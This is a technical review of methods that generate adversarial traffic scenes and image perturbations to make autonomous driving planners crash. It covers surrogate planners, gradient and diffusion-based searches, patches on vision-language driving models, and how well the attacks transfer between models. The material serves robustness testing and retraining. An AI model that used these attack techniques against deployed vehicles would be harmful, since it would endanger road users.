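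Even when two planners share a flaw, a scenario may transfer in only one direction. Under the published rules, boxes 10 centimetres outside a 2.7-metre lane should stop both Apollo and Autoware. Boxes 80 centimetres outside should stop only Autoware, because they are beyond Apollo's buffer. Wan and colleagues don't report replaying one planner's scenarios on the other. If they had, Apollo's scenarios would probably have transferred well to Autoware, while many of Autoware's would have transferred badly to Apollo. The AdvSim matrix shows a similar asymmetry between P3 and PLT. A tester who knows the cause can move the boxes to suit the new planner.

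Li and colleagues' tests of eight systems provide the widest evidence for shared weaknesses. Each system had to decide whether to go ahead of an approaching vehicle or wait. All eight sometimes went when they couldn't clear the conflict point in time. At intersections with yield signs, seven made this mistake in 48 to 72 percent of tests. The rates are high partly because the tests concentrate on the limit of what each car can do. They measure how often a type of mistake recurs, not whether one fixed scenario transfers, because the critical distances depend on each car's acceleration and braking.

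Bug records give weaker support. Chen (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, analysed 1,331 fixes in Apollo and Autoware and found recurring patterns in path planning, data flow and configuration. But similar fixes don't imply that the same traffic would have exposed the bugs in both stacks.

### When the planner is a neural network

Code coverage reveals little about a neural planner. One pass through the network runs nearly all of its code regardless of the traffic, and no line contains a threshold like Apollo's 0.4 metres. Researchers have instead tried counting the neurons that tests activate, with poor results. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that higher neuron coverage doesn't necessarily lead to more faults being found. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making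 Process* (2025) describes an experiment with two networks trained on a simple driving game, in which high coverage wasn't associated with high reward and excessive exploration was enough to reach maximum coverage.

Wan and colleagues suggest that gradients could replace their code-based score if learned planners become mainstream. Gradients would also guide the search toward failures, but they wouldn't give the tester a rule to read, patch or look for in another planner.

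Some of the method still works because few driving systems consist only of a neural network. A tester could still read the hand-written cost terms in PLT, one of the planners in the AdvSim experiments. A tester could also use intermediate signals. After a crash, for example, they could check the detections of NMP, another planner in those experiments, to see whether it had missed the other vehicle or had seen it and driven into its path anyway.

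## Surrogate planners: STRIVE and a copy built from the planner's own planning head

When a planner's gradients are unavailable or take too much compute, a tester can train a differentiable surrogate to imitate the planner, then search for scenarios that make the surrogate crash. These scenarios are useful only if they also crash the real planner, so the value of the search depends on how closely the surrogate imitates it.

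### STRIVE: a traffic model in the planner's place

In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022), Rempe, Philion and colleagues used a model of ordinary traffic as a surrogate. They trained a neural network on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Given a map and two seconds of past motion, the network predicts how every vehicle will move over the next six seconds. Each vehicle has a latent code, a list of 32 numbers that selects one of its many plausible futures. Changing the code might make a car brake later, or turn instead of going straight.

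Their generator, STRIVE, searches over these codes. The ego vehicle has a code as well, even though the real planner decides where it drives. Each of the 200 search steps has four parts:

1. Decode all the codes into paths, including a predicted path for the ego vehicle.
2. Run the real planner among the other vehicles' paths and record where it drives.
3. Change the ego vehicle's code to bring the predicted path closer to the recorded one.
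4. Change the other vehicles' codes to bring one of them closer to the predicted path.

The third part minimises

‖Ŷ − Y‖² − α log p(z),

where Ŷ is the predicted path, Y is the path the planner drove, and p(z) is the plausibility of the code z under the traffic model. Rempe and colleagues set α to 0.00001, so plausibility has little weight here.

The fourth part minimises a weighted sum of squared distances between the other vehicles and the predicted ego path. The weights shrink exponentially with distance, so three possible encounters at 2, 4 and 10 metres would get weights of 88, 12 and 0.03 percent. The search therefore settles on one vehicle and one moment as it runs, whereas AdvSim needs the adversary to be chosen in advance. Other terms keep the traffic plausible and stop the other vehicles from hitting one another.

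STRIVE needs only black-box access, because the planner only has to accept the other vehicles' paths and return its own. Unlike KING's standard gradient, STRIVE's includes the ego vehicle's reaction. The network updates each vehicle in response to the others, so changing the adversary's path also changes the predicted ego path. But the network learned these reactions from recorded human drivers. Adjusting the ego vehicle's code makes the prediction match what the planner just did, but it may not match what the planner would do if the adversary's path changed.

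### Results on two planners

Rempe and colleagues attacked two planners. The first, Replay, repeats the human driver's recorded path whatever happens around it. The second, Rule-based, predicts how other vehicles will move along their lanes and picks the path that covers the most distance at a low estimated risk of collision. It replans five times a second but can't change lanes. The researchers started with 1,200 eight-second scenes and dropped those in which a collision looked unlikely, which left fewer than 500.

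| | Replay | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Base collision rate | 0% | 1.2% |
| Collision rate after the search | 43.7% | 27.4% |
| Excess, in points | 43.7 | 26.2 |
| Share of collisions with an escape path | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| Surrogate's position error | 0.28 m | 1.23 m |

Replay is easy to imitate because it never reacts, so Rule-based is the better test of the surrogate. An error of 1.23 metres is less than a third the length of the planner's car. But Rempe and colleagues computed this error only over scenes where the search caused a solvable collision, about a quarter of the Rule-based scenes. The surrogate may have been less accurate in the other scenes, which could be one reason the search failed there.

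The escape rates seem to conflict with the study by Xiao and colleagues, whose reference driver avoided only 7.3 percent of STRIVE's collisions. But that driver could only brake, and it responded as the scene unfolded. STRIVE's escape search can also steer. It optimises the whole six-second path with the adversary's future motion known, so it can start to evade before a driver would have any reason to. The 86.8 percent therefore probably overestimates how many crashes a competent driver could have avoided.

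Rempe and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient through the real planner with finite differences, changing one number at a time and rerunning the planner. This took several hours per scene, about 40 times as long as STRIVE, which needs six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. The number of planner runs is consistent with that ratio. One adversary with two acceleration values at each of 12 time steps has 24 numbers, so a gradient takes about 25 runs and 300 steps take about 7,500, compared with 200 runs for STRIVE's 200 steps. But finite differences are a weak baseline. The Bayesian optimization in AdvSim used only 75 runs per scene, and Rempe and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are more efficient but did not test one.

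The Rule-based planner is itself a stand-in for the planners in real vehicles. Many of the collisions STRIVE generates for it are head-on, and it can't swerve out of its lane to avoid them. A planner that can swerve might avoid those collisions, but the study didn't replay the scenarios on such a planner.

### Copying the planning head

STRIVE's queries use little compute because its planners accept vehicle positions as input. Seyam and colleagues report 1.4 GPU-hours of rendering per query. At that rate, STRIVE's 200 queries would take 280 GPU-hours for a single scene with a camera-based planner.

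Seyam and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, published a way around this in October 2026. They attacked SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two end-to-end models with public weights. In both models, a perception part turns camera images into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the surrounding road users and lanes. The planning head then turns the features into a path.

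The two heads choose that path differently. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes several paths for the current command (left, right or straight), sets the score of any path that would hit another vehicle to zero, and takes the path with the highest score. The head in *DiffusionDrive* (2025) adds noise to 18 typical paths, refines them with a diffusion model, and also takes the highest-scoring result.

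The surrogate keeps the head, with its weights frozen, and replaces everything before it:

π̂(b) = f(A(b)).

Here b is the true state of the scene, including every road user's position and past motion, the lanes, and the ego vehicle's own state. The adapter A is a network that converts b into the features that the planning head f takes as input. It has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86.2 million for SparseDrive and 92.1 million for DiffusionDrive.

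To train the adapter, the researchers ran each planner on recorded nuScenes drives and saved the features c and the chosen path τ. The training minimises

L = λ₁ ‖A(b) − c‖² + λ₂ ‖π̂(b) − τ‖²,

with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. The first term makes the adapter's features resemble those that the planner computed from its cameras. The second compares the resulting paths, so it penalises feature errors that change the head's decision, even if they are small.

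This design assumes that the planner crashes because it decides badly, not because it fails to detect the other vehicle. Seyam and colleagues checked this in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and adds a vehicle on a collision course. In about 96 percent of its collisions, each planner, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, had detected the other vehicle at least half of the time it was 5 to 35 metres away. With a threshold of 70 percent of the time, the figure was 92.5 percent for SparseDrive and 89.3 percent for DiffusionDrive. But a planner can detect a vehicle and still misjudge its speed, and the surrogate can't reproduce such errors because it receives the true values.

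The adapter also lacks some information that the heads normally use. SparseDrive's head receives a feature taken directly from the front camera, partly to cover obstacles that the detector misses. DiffusionDrive's head also reads camera features, according to *Supplementary Material for DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The adapter has to approximate these features from positions and lanes alone.

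Seyam and colleagues confirmed that each copied head reproduces the planner's path when given the recorded features, and found that the surrogate's gradients are finite and similar in size across scenes. Neither check shows that the gradients point in the right direction, which determines whether an attack on a surrogate works on its target.

### Searching for fifty scenes

The search controls one vehicle, the attacker, through its acceleration and steering angle at every time step. The main loss term pulls the attacker towards the ego path that the surrogate predicts, and another makes the attacker and the ego vehicle arrive at the same time. Further terms keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. The surrogate replans several times during the scene, so the predicted ego path changes as the attacker moves.

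Gradient descent alone tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. The researchers therefore use MAP-Elites, a search method that sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. The grid has five ranges of approach angle and five of the time gap at contact, and the best attack is the one that comes closest to the ego vehicle. Each scene gets up to 60 searches of 40 gradient steps. The researchers keep only the closest attack from each scene, so the grid promotes variety during the search but doesn't guarantee it in the final set.

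A second search, which doesn't involve the planner, then holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for ways to escape, from braking to accelerating and from left to right. This search removes the 15 percent of attacks judged unsolvable. Unlike STRIVE's escape search, it allows for a reaction delay. For each remaining attack, the escape with the most clearance becomes the path the planner should learn. The researchers rendered 50 scenes per planner as video and trained each planner's head on a mix of these videos and ordinary driving.

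The surrogate search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering the 50 scenes took another 70. A search with the real planner would take an estimated 4,300 GPU-hours, which roughly matches 60 renders of each of the 50 scenes at 1.4 GPU-hours per render. By that estimate, the surrogate search uses about 140 times less GPU time, or 43 times less including the final rendering.

The two searches are unequal. With the real planner, 60 renders would test 60 candidates per scene, while the surrogate search refines up to 60 candidates over 40 steps each. But a good black-box method might need fewer than 60 candidates to find a crash. Seyam and colleagues did not run one, so the 4,300 hours are calculated, not measured.

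### How often the surrogate is right

Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner at 5,119 moments from nuScenes drives outside the training set. At each moment, they checked whether the surrogate's or the planner's plan led to a collision within three seconds. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions by the real planner | 82 | 68 |
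| Collisions predicted by the surrogate | 78 | 55 |
| Predicted collisions that were real | 47 | 37 |
| Precision | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Recall | 0.573 | 0.544 |

Precision is the share of predicted collisions that also happen with the real planner. About four in ten of the surrogate's predicted collisions do not happen with SparseDrive, and about one in three with DiffusionDrive. The predictions are still far better than chance, because the real planners collide at only about 1.5 percent of all the moments tested. Checking the cases the surrogate flags would find 38 times as many SparseDrive collisions as checking the same number of random cases, and 51 times as many for DiffusionDrive.

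Recall is the share of real collisions that the surrogate predicts. The surrogate misses 43 percent of SparseDrive's collisions and 46 percent of DiffusionDrive's. The researchers consider this acceptable for generating training scenes, because a missed failure only reduces coverage. It is a serious limitation for safety testing, because finding no failures on the surrogate is weak evidence that the planner is safe.

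With so few collisions, each precision and recall figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the differences between the two planners may be noise. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because neighbouring nuScenes samples are half a second apart and often show the same situation.

The paper's other measure of fidelity, the average distance between the surrogate's path and the planner's, is less informative. For SparseDrive, this distance is 0.62 metres, which is 1.02 times the distance between SparseDrive's path and the human driver's. For DiffusionDrive, the ratio is 1.12. A model that returned the human driver's path would have a ratio of 1.00, so it would score slightly better than the surrogate despite containing no information about the planner.

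These figures come from ordinary driving, whereas a search looks for unusual scenes. It may end up in scenes where the surrogate's prediction is wrong, because a crash that only the surrogate predicts lowers the search loss as much as a real one. The rendered attack scenes provide some evidence on this. Before any retraining, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50.

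About 64 percent of the rendered scenes expose a real failure of SparseDrive, and 52 percent expose one of DiffusionDrive. Both planners collide in fewer than 2 percent of ordinary moments, so the attacks cause nearly all of these crashes. SparseDrive's rate is close to its precision in ordinary driving. DiffusionDrive's rate is 15 points below its own precision there, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points.

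Scenes in which the planners avoided a collision aren't all surrogate errors. The search keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle, even if the surrogate doesn't predict a collision, and Seyam and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 the surrogate expected to end in a collision. The generated video may also change what the planner perceives, so the researchers used only real images for the precision and recall figures.

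### Training on the other planner's scenes

To test transfer, Seyam and colleagues trained each planner on scenes made for itself, scenes made for the other planner, and scenes made for no particular planner, then measured collision rates in NeuroNCAP. Rates are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained planners, and reductions are in percentage points.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive | Reduction | DiffusionDrive | Reduction |
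|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | – | 37.5% | – |
| Made for SparseDrive | 12.2% | 15.8 | 30.8% | 6.7 |
| Made for DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 12.3 | 19.2% | 18.3 |
| Scripted attacks | 17.9% | 10.1 | 34.3% | 3.2 |
| Scripted attacks, better escape paths | – | – | 30.8% | 6.7 |
| Challenger-style attacks | 19.1% | 8.9 | 38.8% | −1.3 |

When trained on the other planner's scenes, SparseDrive keeps 12.3 points of its 15.8-point reduction, or 78 percent, while DiffusionDrive keeps 37 percent of its own. These percentages measure training benefit, not how often a scene that crashes one planner also crashes the other. Running each planner on the other's 50 rendered scenes would have tested that. A planner can benefit from training on a scene it already survives, because the escape path may teach it to keep a larger distance.

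DiffusionDrive's retained share looks less like transfer when compared with the result from scripted scenes, which contain stationary and oncoming vehicles placed without reference to any planner. When the researchers added escape paths to the scripted scenes, using the same solver as for their own scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8 percent, the same rate as with SparseDrive's scenes. The search against SparseDrive therefore gave DiffusionDrive no measurable benefit beyond that of scripted attacks.

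The same may be true of SparseDrive, but the paper doesn't report its results for scripted attacks with the better escape paths. Scripted attacks with the older paths already accounted for 10.1 points of its 15.8-point reduction. The better paths added 3.5 points for DiffusionDrive. A similar increase would bring SparseDrive's reduction to 13.6 points, more than the 12.3 points from DiffusionDrive's scenes. SparseDrive seems to improve with almost any adversarial training data.

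DiffusionDrive's own scenes did 11.6 points better than the scripted ones. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the gradients encode weaknesses specific to each planner, because every training run on a planner's own scenes scored higher than every run on the other planner's. If the source of the scenes made no difference, this would happen by chance in one of 20 experiments for each planner. But the three runs appear to share a single set of 50 scenes, so they don't show how much the result would vary with a new search.

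The types of attack could also explain the gap. The attacks on DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while those on SparseDrive also include head-on approaches and cars braking in front. NeuroNCAP tests stationary, frontal and side collisions, and both planners improved most on side collisions, which the scripted scenes don't cover. Perhaps a planner-blind set with plenty of cut-ins would have helped DiffusionDrive just as much.

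KING holds the real planner's path fixed during each gradient step and updates it only between steps. In its experiment, adding the planner's gradient brought no improvement. Treating the surrogate's predicted path the same way would show whether the planning head's gradient matters. Seyam and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the benefit of their surrogate may come from its predicted paths alone.

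The two planners are also closely related. Liao and colleagues built the nuScenes version of DiffusionDrive from SparseDrive's published perception weights and replaced the planning module. The table therefore mainly compares two planning heads, and planners from separate companies could differ much more. Training settings may also partly explain the gap between 78 and 37 percent, because SparseDrive's head used a learning rate at least ten times that of DiffusionDrive's, and different layers were trainable.

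Whatever the reason, the method works for developers, since each planner's collision rate fell by about half in NeuroNCAP and hardly changed in ordinary nuScenes driving. STRIVE's scenes had a less favourable effect on the Rule-based planner. When Rempe and colleagues retuned its settings on a mix of generated and ordinary scenes, its collision rate fell from 68.6 to 51.4 percent on held-out attacks but rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent in ordinary traffic. They fixed the increase in ordinary traffic by adding a second group of settings for dangerous situations.

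### Without the planning head

A tester without access to the planning head can't copy it or record the features it receives. The second term of the adapter's training loss would still work, because it needs only the scene and the path the planner chose. With enough of these pairs, the tester could train a complete imitation from scratch. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) lists this as one of two ways to attack a closed system; the other is to estimate gradients from queries.

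Ordinary driving contains few failures for a surrogate to learn from. SparseDrive's plans collided at only 82 of the 5,119 nuScenes moments, so a surrogate trained from scratch to imitate the planner would mostly learn how it behaves when nothing goes wrong. A copied head should keep more of the planner's behaviour in unusual traffic, but how much more is unknown because Seyam and colleagues didn't compare their surrogate with one trained from scratch.

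The tester could instead build the surrogate during the search, from tests chosen to be informative. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) examines such methods on industrial driver-assistance systems. These methods refine the surrogate after each batch of tests and use it to guide the search or replace some simulations. The Bayesian optimization that Wang and colleagues used in AdvSim is a simple version that predicts only the danger score, not the planner's path.

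Results from other systems can provide a starting point for predicting a new system's failures. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, trained networks to predict one agent's failures, then corrected them with test results from another. They tested this method on two multi-agent games and a simulated walking robot, not on vehicles. The table shows average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a predictor ranks real failures above harmless cases.

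| | Pursuit game | Navigation game | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor from another agent | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Retrained on 10,000 tests of the target | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Retrained on 150,000 tests of the target | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues also tried a method for when fewer tests can be run, which combines three existing predictors and learns how much weight to give each. With 10,000 tests it reached 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22. However, one of the predictors came from the target agent itself, and the method gave it at least 92 percent of the weight. Outsiders wouldn't have that predictor, so the retraining results are a better guide to what they could achieve.

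Even 10,000 tests are practical only in a simulator that needs little compute. Running them on a camera-based planner that needs 1.4 GPU-hours of rendering per test would take 14,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the estimated GPU time for searching against the real planner directly.

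## Challenger: traffic manoeuvres and image perturbations compared across camera-based models

Seyam and colleagues copied the planning head of a camera-based planner so that they could search against it without rendering every candidate. *Challenger* also avoids rendering every candidate, because its search doesn't use a planner. It looks for manoeuvres that bring another car close to the ego vehicle, renders them as video, and then runs four end-to-end models on the video. Other studies leave the traffic unchanged and alter the camera images. Comparing the two kinds of test can help show whether manoeuvres transfer better because every planner has to deal with the same car.

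### A search without a planner

*Challenger* starts from a recorded nuScenes scene and picks a background vehicle at random as the adversary. At fixed moments in the scene, it plans the adversary's next stretch of driving:

1. Draw a batch of candidate paths from a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving.
2. Simulate how the chosen vehicle would follow each path, using a steering and speed controller and a bicycle model.
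3. Score the simulated paths. The score rewards close approaches to the ego vehicle and penalises leaving the road or touching anything, including the ego vehicle.
4. Resample the batch so that high-scoring paths appear more often, add noise, and let the diffusion model remove it. This produces variations that still resemble normal driving.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best path.

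The program discards the scene if the adversary hits anything or if the ego vehicle could no longer safely follow its recorded path. A video generator then renders the remaining scenes from six camera positions. Each scene takes 819 seconds on a server with four graphics cards, and rendering accounts for 395 of them. Running a camera-based planner on the candidates would add that rendering time for each one.

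In an experiment on 20 scenes, UniAD, one of the four models, collided in 6.17 percent of samples with the full method, 3.49 percent without the repeated refinement, and 0.13 percent without the score. A score based only on where the ego vehicle drove is therefore enough to find traffic that UniAD handles badly. KING's direct gradient also does not account for how the planner would react.

### Collision rates on original, re-rendered and adversarial scenes

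The 150 original scenes contain 6,019 samples, and the 156 adversarial ones contain 6,115. A sample is one moment at which the model plans the next three seconds. *Challenger* also re-renders the original scenes without changing the traffic, to check whether generated video alone causes collisions. The table gives the average of the collision rates at one, two and three seconds.

| Model | Original video | Re-rendered | Adversarial | Excess over re-rendered, in points |
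|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 3.6 |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 6.7 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 0.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 1.5 |

The re-rendered scenes are the better baseline because the adversarial video comes from the same generator. Rendering adds at most about 0.1 points, so it explains little of the excess. It has a larger effect on the relative increases that *Challenger* reports, which use the original video as the baseline. DiffusionDrive's published increase of 15.9 times its base rate falls to about nine times when measured against re-rendered video.

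The differences between models are less reliable than the increase within each model, because *Challenger* used each model's default evaluation settings, which can differ. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied a single protocol to ordinary nuScenes driving and counted plans that came within one metre of another road user. The rates were nearly equal, at 8.1 percent for UniAD, 7.7 for VAD and 7.4 for SparseDrive. That study scored the plans before UniAD and SparseDrive applied their final collision-avoidance steps. These steps may account for part of SparseDrive's low collision rate in *Challenger*.

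The test is also open loop. The adversary never touches a vehicle on the recorded path, so a model that reproduced that path exactly would never collide. But the search favours near misses, and a plan that drifts half a metre towards the adversary may hit it. SparseDrive's plans are about 0.6 metres from the human path on average in ordinary driving, according to figures from Seyam and colleagues. Some of the collisions may therefore come from small deviations that the car would correct when it replanned.

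Open-loop results can be a poor guide to driving, although *Challenger* calls its open-loop setting "conservative". Of the training sets that Seyam and colleagues compared, training on Challenger-style scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on *Challenger*'s open-loop test but didn't reduce its closed-loop collisions. Adversarial traffic can still impair closed-loop driving. In the closed-loop tests in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD both drove well without adversarial vehicles and markedly worse with them. Both models are therefore vulnerable to adversarial traffic, but this result doesn't show that the same scenes defeat both.

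### Do the same scenes break different models?

To test transfer, *Challenger* generates a pool of scenes, runs one model on them, and keeps the scenes in which that model collides in at least one sample. It then counts how many of the kept scenes also make each other model collide at least once. The rates below come from the version published at IASEAI 2026, except for the last row, which is an estimate.

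| Scenes kept because this model failed | UniAD fails | VAD fails | SparseDrive fails | DiffusionDrive fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 81.5% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| VAD | 68.8% | – | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| SparseDrive | 44.7% | 59.6% | – | 85.1% |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | – |
| All scenes, if the pool had 156 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 64% |

*Challenger* concludes that current systems may share vulnerabilities, but it doesn't report each model's failure rate on the scenes before filtering, which is needed as a control. If DiffusionDrive fails in 64 percent of all scenes, for example, its 63 percent failure rate on scenes that broke UniAD is no evidence that the two models share failures.

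All twelve published rates are consistent with a single pool of scenes in which UniAD failed in 81, VAD in 96, SparseDrive in 94 and DiffusionDrive in 100. These are the smallest whole numbers that fit the rates. *Challenger* doesn't give the size of the pool, but if it was the set of 156 adversarial scenes, the unfiltered rates are those in the last row.

Under that assumption, only two pairs of models share more failures than chance would produce. DiffusionDrive fails in 85 percent of the scenes that broke SparseDrive, but in only 32 percent of those SparseDrive survived. The other pair, UniAD and VAD, shows a similar link. UniAD and DiffusionDrive show no such link, since DiffusionDrive fails in 63 percent of the scenes that broke UniAD and 65 percent of those that didn't.

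The two models in each linked pair have related designs. DiffusionDrive builds on SparseDrive, while UniAD and VAD both plan from a top-down grid of image features. Perhaps all four models make errors large enough to cause a collision when a car passes closely, but only related models make them in the same scenes. Selecting scenes where one model fails would then favour scenes that are hard for related models, as SafeBench's selection rule did.

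This reading depends on the pool size. With 300 scenes, the unfiltered rates would be 27 to 33 percent, and all twelve published rates would indicate transfer. The overlaps between failures require at least 140 scenes, so a pool of 156 is possible, but confirming the pool size would require the missing count.

High failure rates are also easy to reach because a scene counts as a failure if the model collides in just one of its roughly 39 samples. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of colliding in each sample would fail in 55 percent of scenes. The measure also ignores how often a model fails within a scene. SparseDrive failed in more scenes than UniAD, although it collides within three seconds in only 2.4 percent of adversarial samples, compared with 7.0 percent for UniAD.

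### Changing the image instead of the traffic

An image perturbation changes only the camera images and leaves every road user in place. *Off the Rails* tested DiffusionDrive and three versions of a planner called GTRS on one another's perturbations. The results use the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores plans from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort.

Some of the effect carries over between models in the GTRS family. GTRS-Dense scores 0.86 on clean images, 0.57 with its own perturbation and 0.78 with the one made for GTRS-DP, so the transferred perturbation causes about 30 percent of the drop caused by its own. GTRS-DP falls from 0.87 to 0.09 with its own perturbation but only to 0.81 with the one made for GTRS-Dense, which is 9 percent of the drop. The three GTRS versions share an image network, image preparation steps and a module that builds top-down features.

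The collision figures are weaker evidence of transfer than the scores, because GTRS-Dense had only three more collisions with the perturbation from GTRS-DP than on clean images, which could be chance. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 79 scenarios. GTRS-Dense collided in 5 scenarios on clean images, 16 with its own perturbation and 8 with the one from GTRS-DP.

*Off the Rails* describes transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS models as near zero but gives no figures. It attributes the poor transfer partly to differences in image processing. DiffusionDrive uses a different image network and a quarter as many pixels, so a pattern tuned for one model is processed differently by the other.

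In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026; a different group from NMP's) report "robust cross-model transferability" of their attacks between models of very different designs. They tested TransFuser and SimLingo, which uses a language model to drive. Both contain transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weigh together. They count an attack as successful if the planned path hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from its lane.

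| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Made for TransFuser, tested on TransFuser | 69–88% |
| Made for SimLingo, tested on SimLingo | 86–87% |
| Made for SimLingo, tested on TransFuser | 12.8% |
| Made for TransFuser, tested on SimLingo | 46.7% |

The 46.7 percent is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the five rival methods in the same test reached 45 to 51 percent. One of them, NCF, succeeded in 45 percent of cases on SimLingo with images made for TransFuser, but in only 25 to 32 percent with images made for SimLingo itself. On TransFuser, the images made for that model succeeded in only 7 to 15 percent of cases. With results like these, NCF probably isn't transferring anything specific from one model to the other.

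A more likely explanation is that SimLingo often fails the success test on TransFuser's images even without an effective attack, because the two models were trained on separate sets of images from different cameras and routes. Zeng and colleagues don't publish SimLingo's failure rate on clean images from the TransFuser set, so the share of failures caused by the attack is unknown and may be close to zero. Transfer from SimLingo to TransFuser is low even before subtracting failures on clean images.

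Some results with altered images are stronger. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested printed-style patches on three driving models that combine images with language. Mean transfer rates were 0.82 at a crosswalk and 0.83 on a highway. The study attributes this transfer to the models' similar image encoders, the networks that turn an image into features. Two of the models use an encoder called CLIP, and the third, OmniDrive, uses a variant of it and was somewhat less affected. This fits the partial transfer among the GTRS models, though the rates aren't comparable with a drop in driving score.

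However, perturbations may transfer poorly even between related models. *UniAda* (2026) generated perturbations on the driving model CILRS and tested them on the related model CILR. All three methods it compared showed "weak transferability".

### Perception errors with a narrow effect

A tester can also change the list of detected objects that reaches the planner, instead of altering the image. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, with black-box access to two planners in CARLA. One planner chooses paths by optimisation, and the other follows its lane with a simple rule for keeping its distance. They introduced missed detections and small shifts in the detected position or direction of other cars.

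Some errors that caused a failure were tiny. In a left turn, the planner collided after one missed detection out of 384, combined with position errors averaging 12 centimetres. Yet the researchers had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detection errors produced no collision in any scenario. On standard measures of perception quality, most of the harmful error sequences scored above 99 percent of the detector's normal output.

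Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the errors to test how precise they had to be to cause a failure. The share that still caused a failure dropped quickly, while perception quality stayed high for longer. The failures are therefore isolated, since slightly different error sequences of similar quality can be harmless. A different planner would reach each point in the road at a slightly different time, so it would probably avoid many of these failures.

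That last step is an inference, because the study reports no test of one planner's errors on the other. The two planners also drove different scenarios, which would have made such a test difficult. Some perception errors should transfer well. In the lane-following scenario, the search needed at least 63 missed detections to cause a collision. A planner that doesn't see the car ahead for that long is likely to hit it whatever its design.

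### Does the physical change explain the difference?

If manoeuvres transfer better because they change the traffic, they should harm models of many designs, while image perturbations should mostly harm models similar to the source model.

The results broadly match the prediction. *Challenger*'s scenes raised the collision rate of all four models. *FocalAD* (2025) reports that the average collision rate of its own planner, which was not among the four, also rose, from 0.09 percent on nuScenes to 0.97 percent on the adversarial set. *Off the Rails* found hardly any effect across designs, and the result from Zeng and colleagues is too poorly controlled to count against that finding.

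However, a manoeuvre can be hard for every model without making them all fail in the same scenes. If *Challenger*'s pool had 156 scenes, only the two related pairs of models failed in the same scenes more often than chance would predict. Image perturbations similarly carried over best between models with shared parts. With a pool of that size, the physical explanation would explain why collisions rose overall, but not which scenes a given model fails.

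The two kinds of attack also differ in whether they were fitted to a model. *Challenger*'s manoeuvres were not, so they had no planner-specific effect to lose, whereas the image perturbations were optimised on their source model. AdvSim offers a closer comparison because it tailored manoeuvres to each system. Its manoeuvres retained 12 percent of their effect when transferred from NMP to PLT and 52 percent from P3 to PLT, while the image perturbations retained 30 percent from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense. These percentages measure different things, but they don't clearly show that tailored manoeuvres transfer better between related models than tailored image changes do.

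Image changes that resemble real road conditions are an intermediate case. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) altered images to mislead a model that draws road maps, then tested them on VAD. In one of its two tests, natural-looking changes moved VAD's plans further than pixel noise or patches did. In the other, all three moved the plans by about 0.45 metres. These results give the hypothesis some support, but a shifted plan isn't necessarily dangerous.

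### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A direct test would apply traffic manoeuvres and image perturbations to the same models, starting from the same scenes. *Challenger* and *Off the Rails* both include DiffusionDrive, but in different versions and on different benchmarks. Both kinds of attack should also have the same access to the source model, and the targets should include close relatives of that model as well as models with separate image networks.

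Equal budgets are harder to define, because pixel brightness and metres of steering have no common unit. A tester could give both attacks the same computing time, or adjust them until each raised the source's collision rate by the same amount, say 30 percentage points, and then compare the excess on every target. Without matching the effect on the source, a weak manoeuvre and a strong image perturbation could differ in transfer only because one attack was stronger.

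The definition of failure also has to match. *Off the Rails* counts an attack as successful if it lowers the driving score at all. By that measure, a patch of random texture succeeded every time against GTRS-Aug in one driving log, even though it did not change the planner's collision rate. Closed-loop collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided would be a better common measure.

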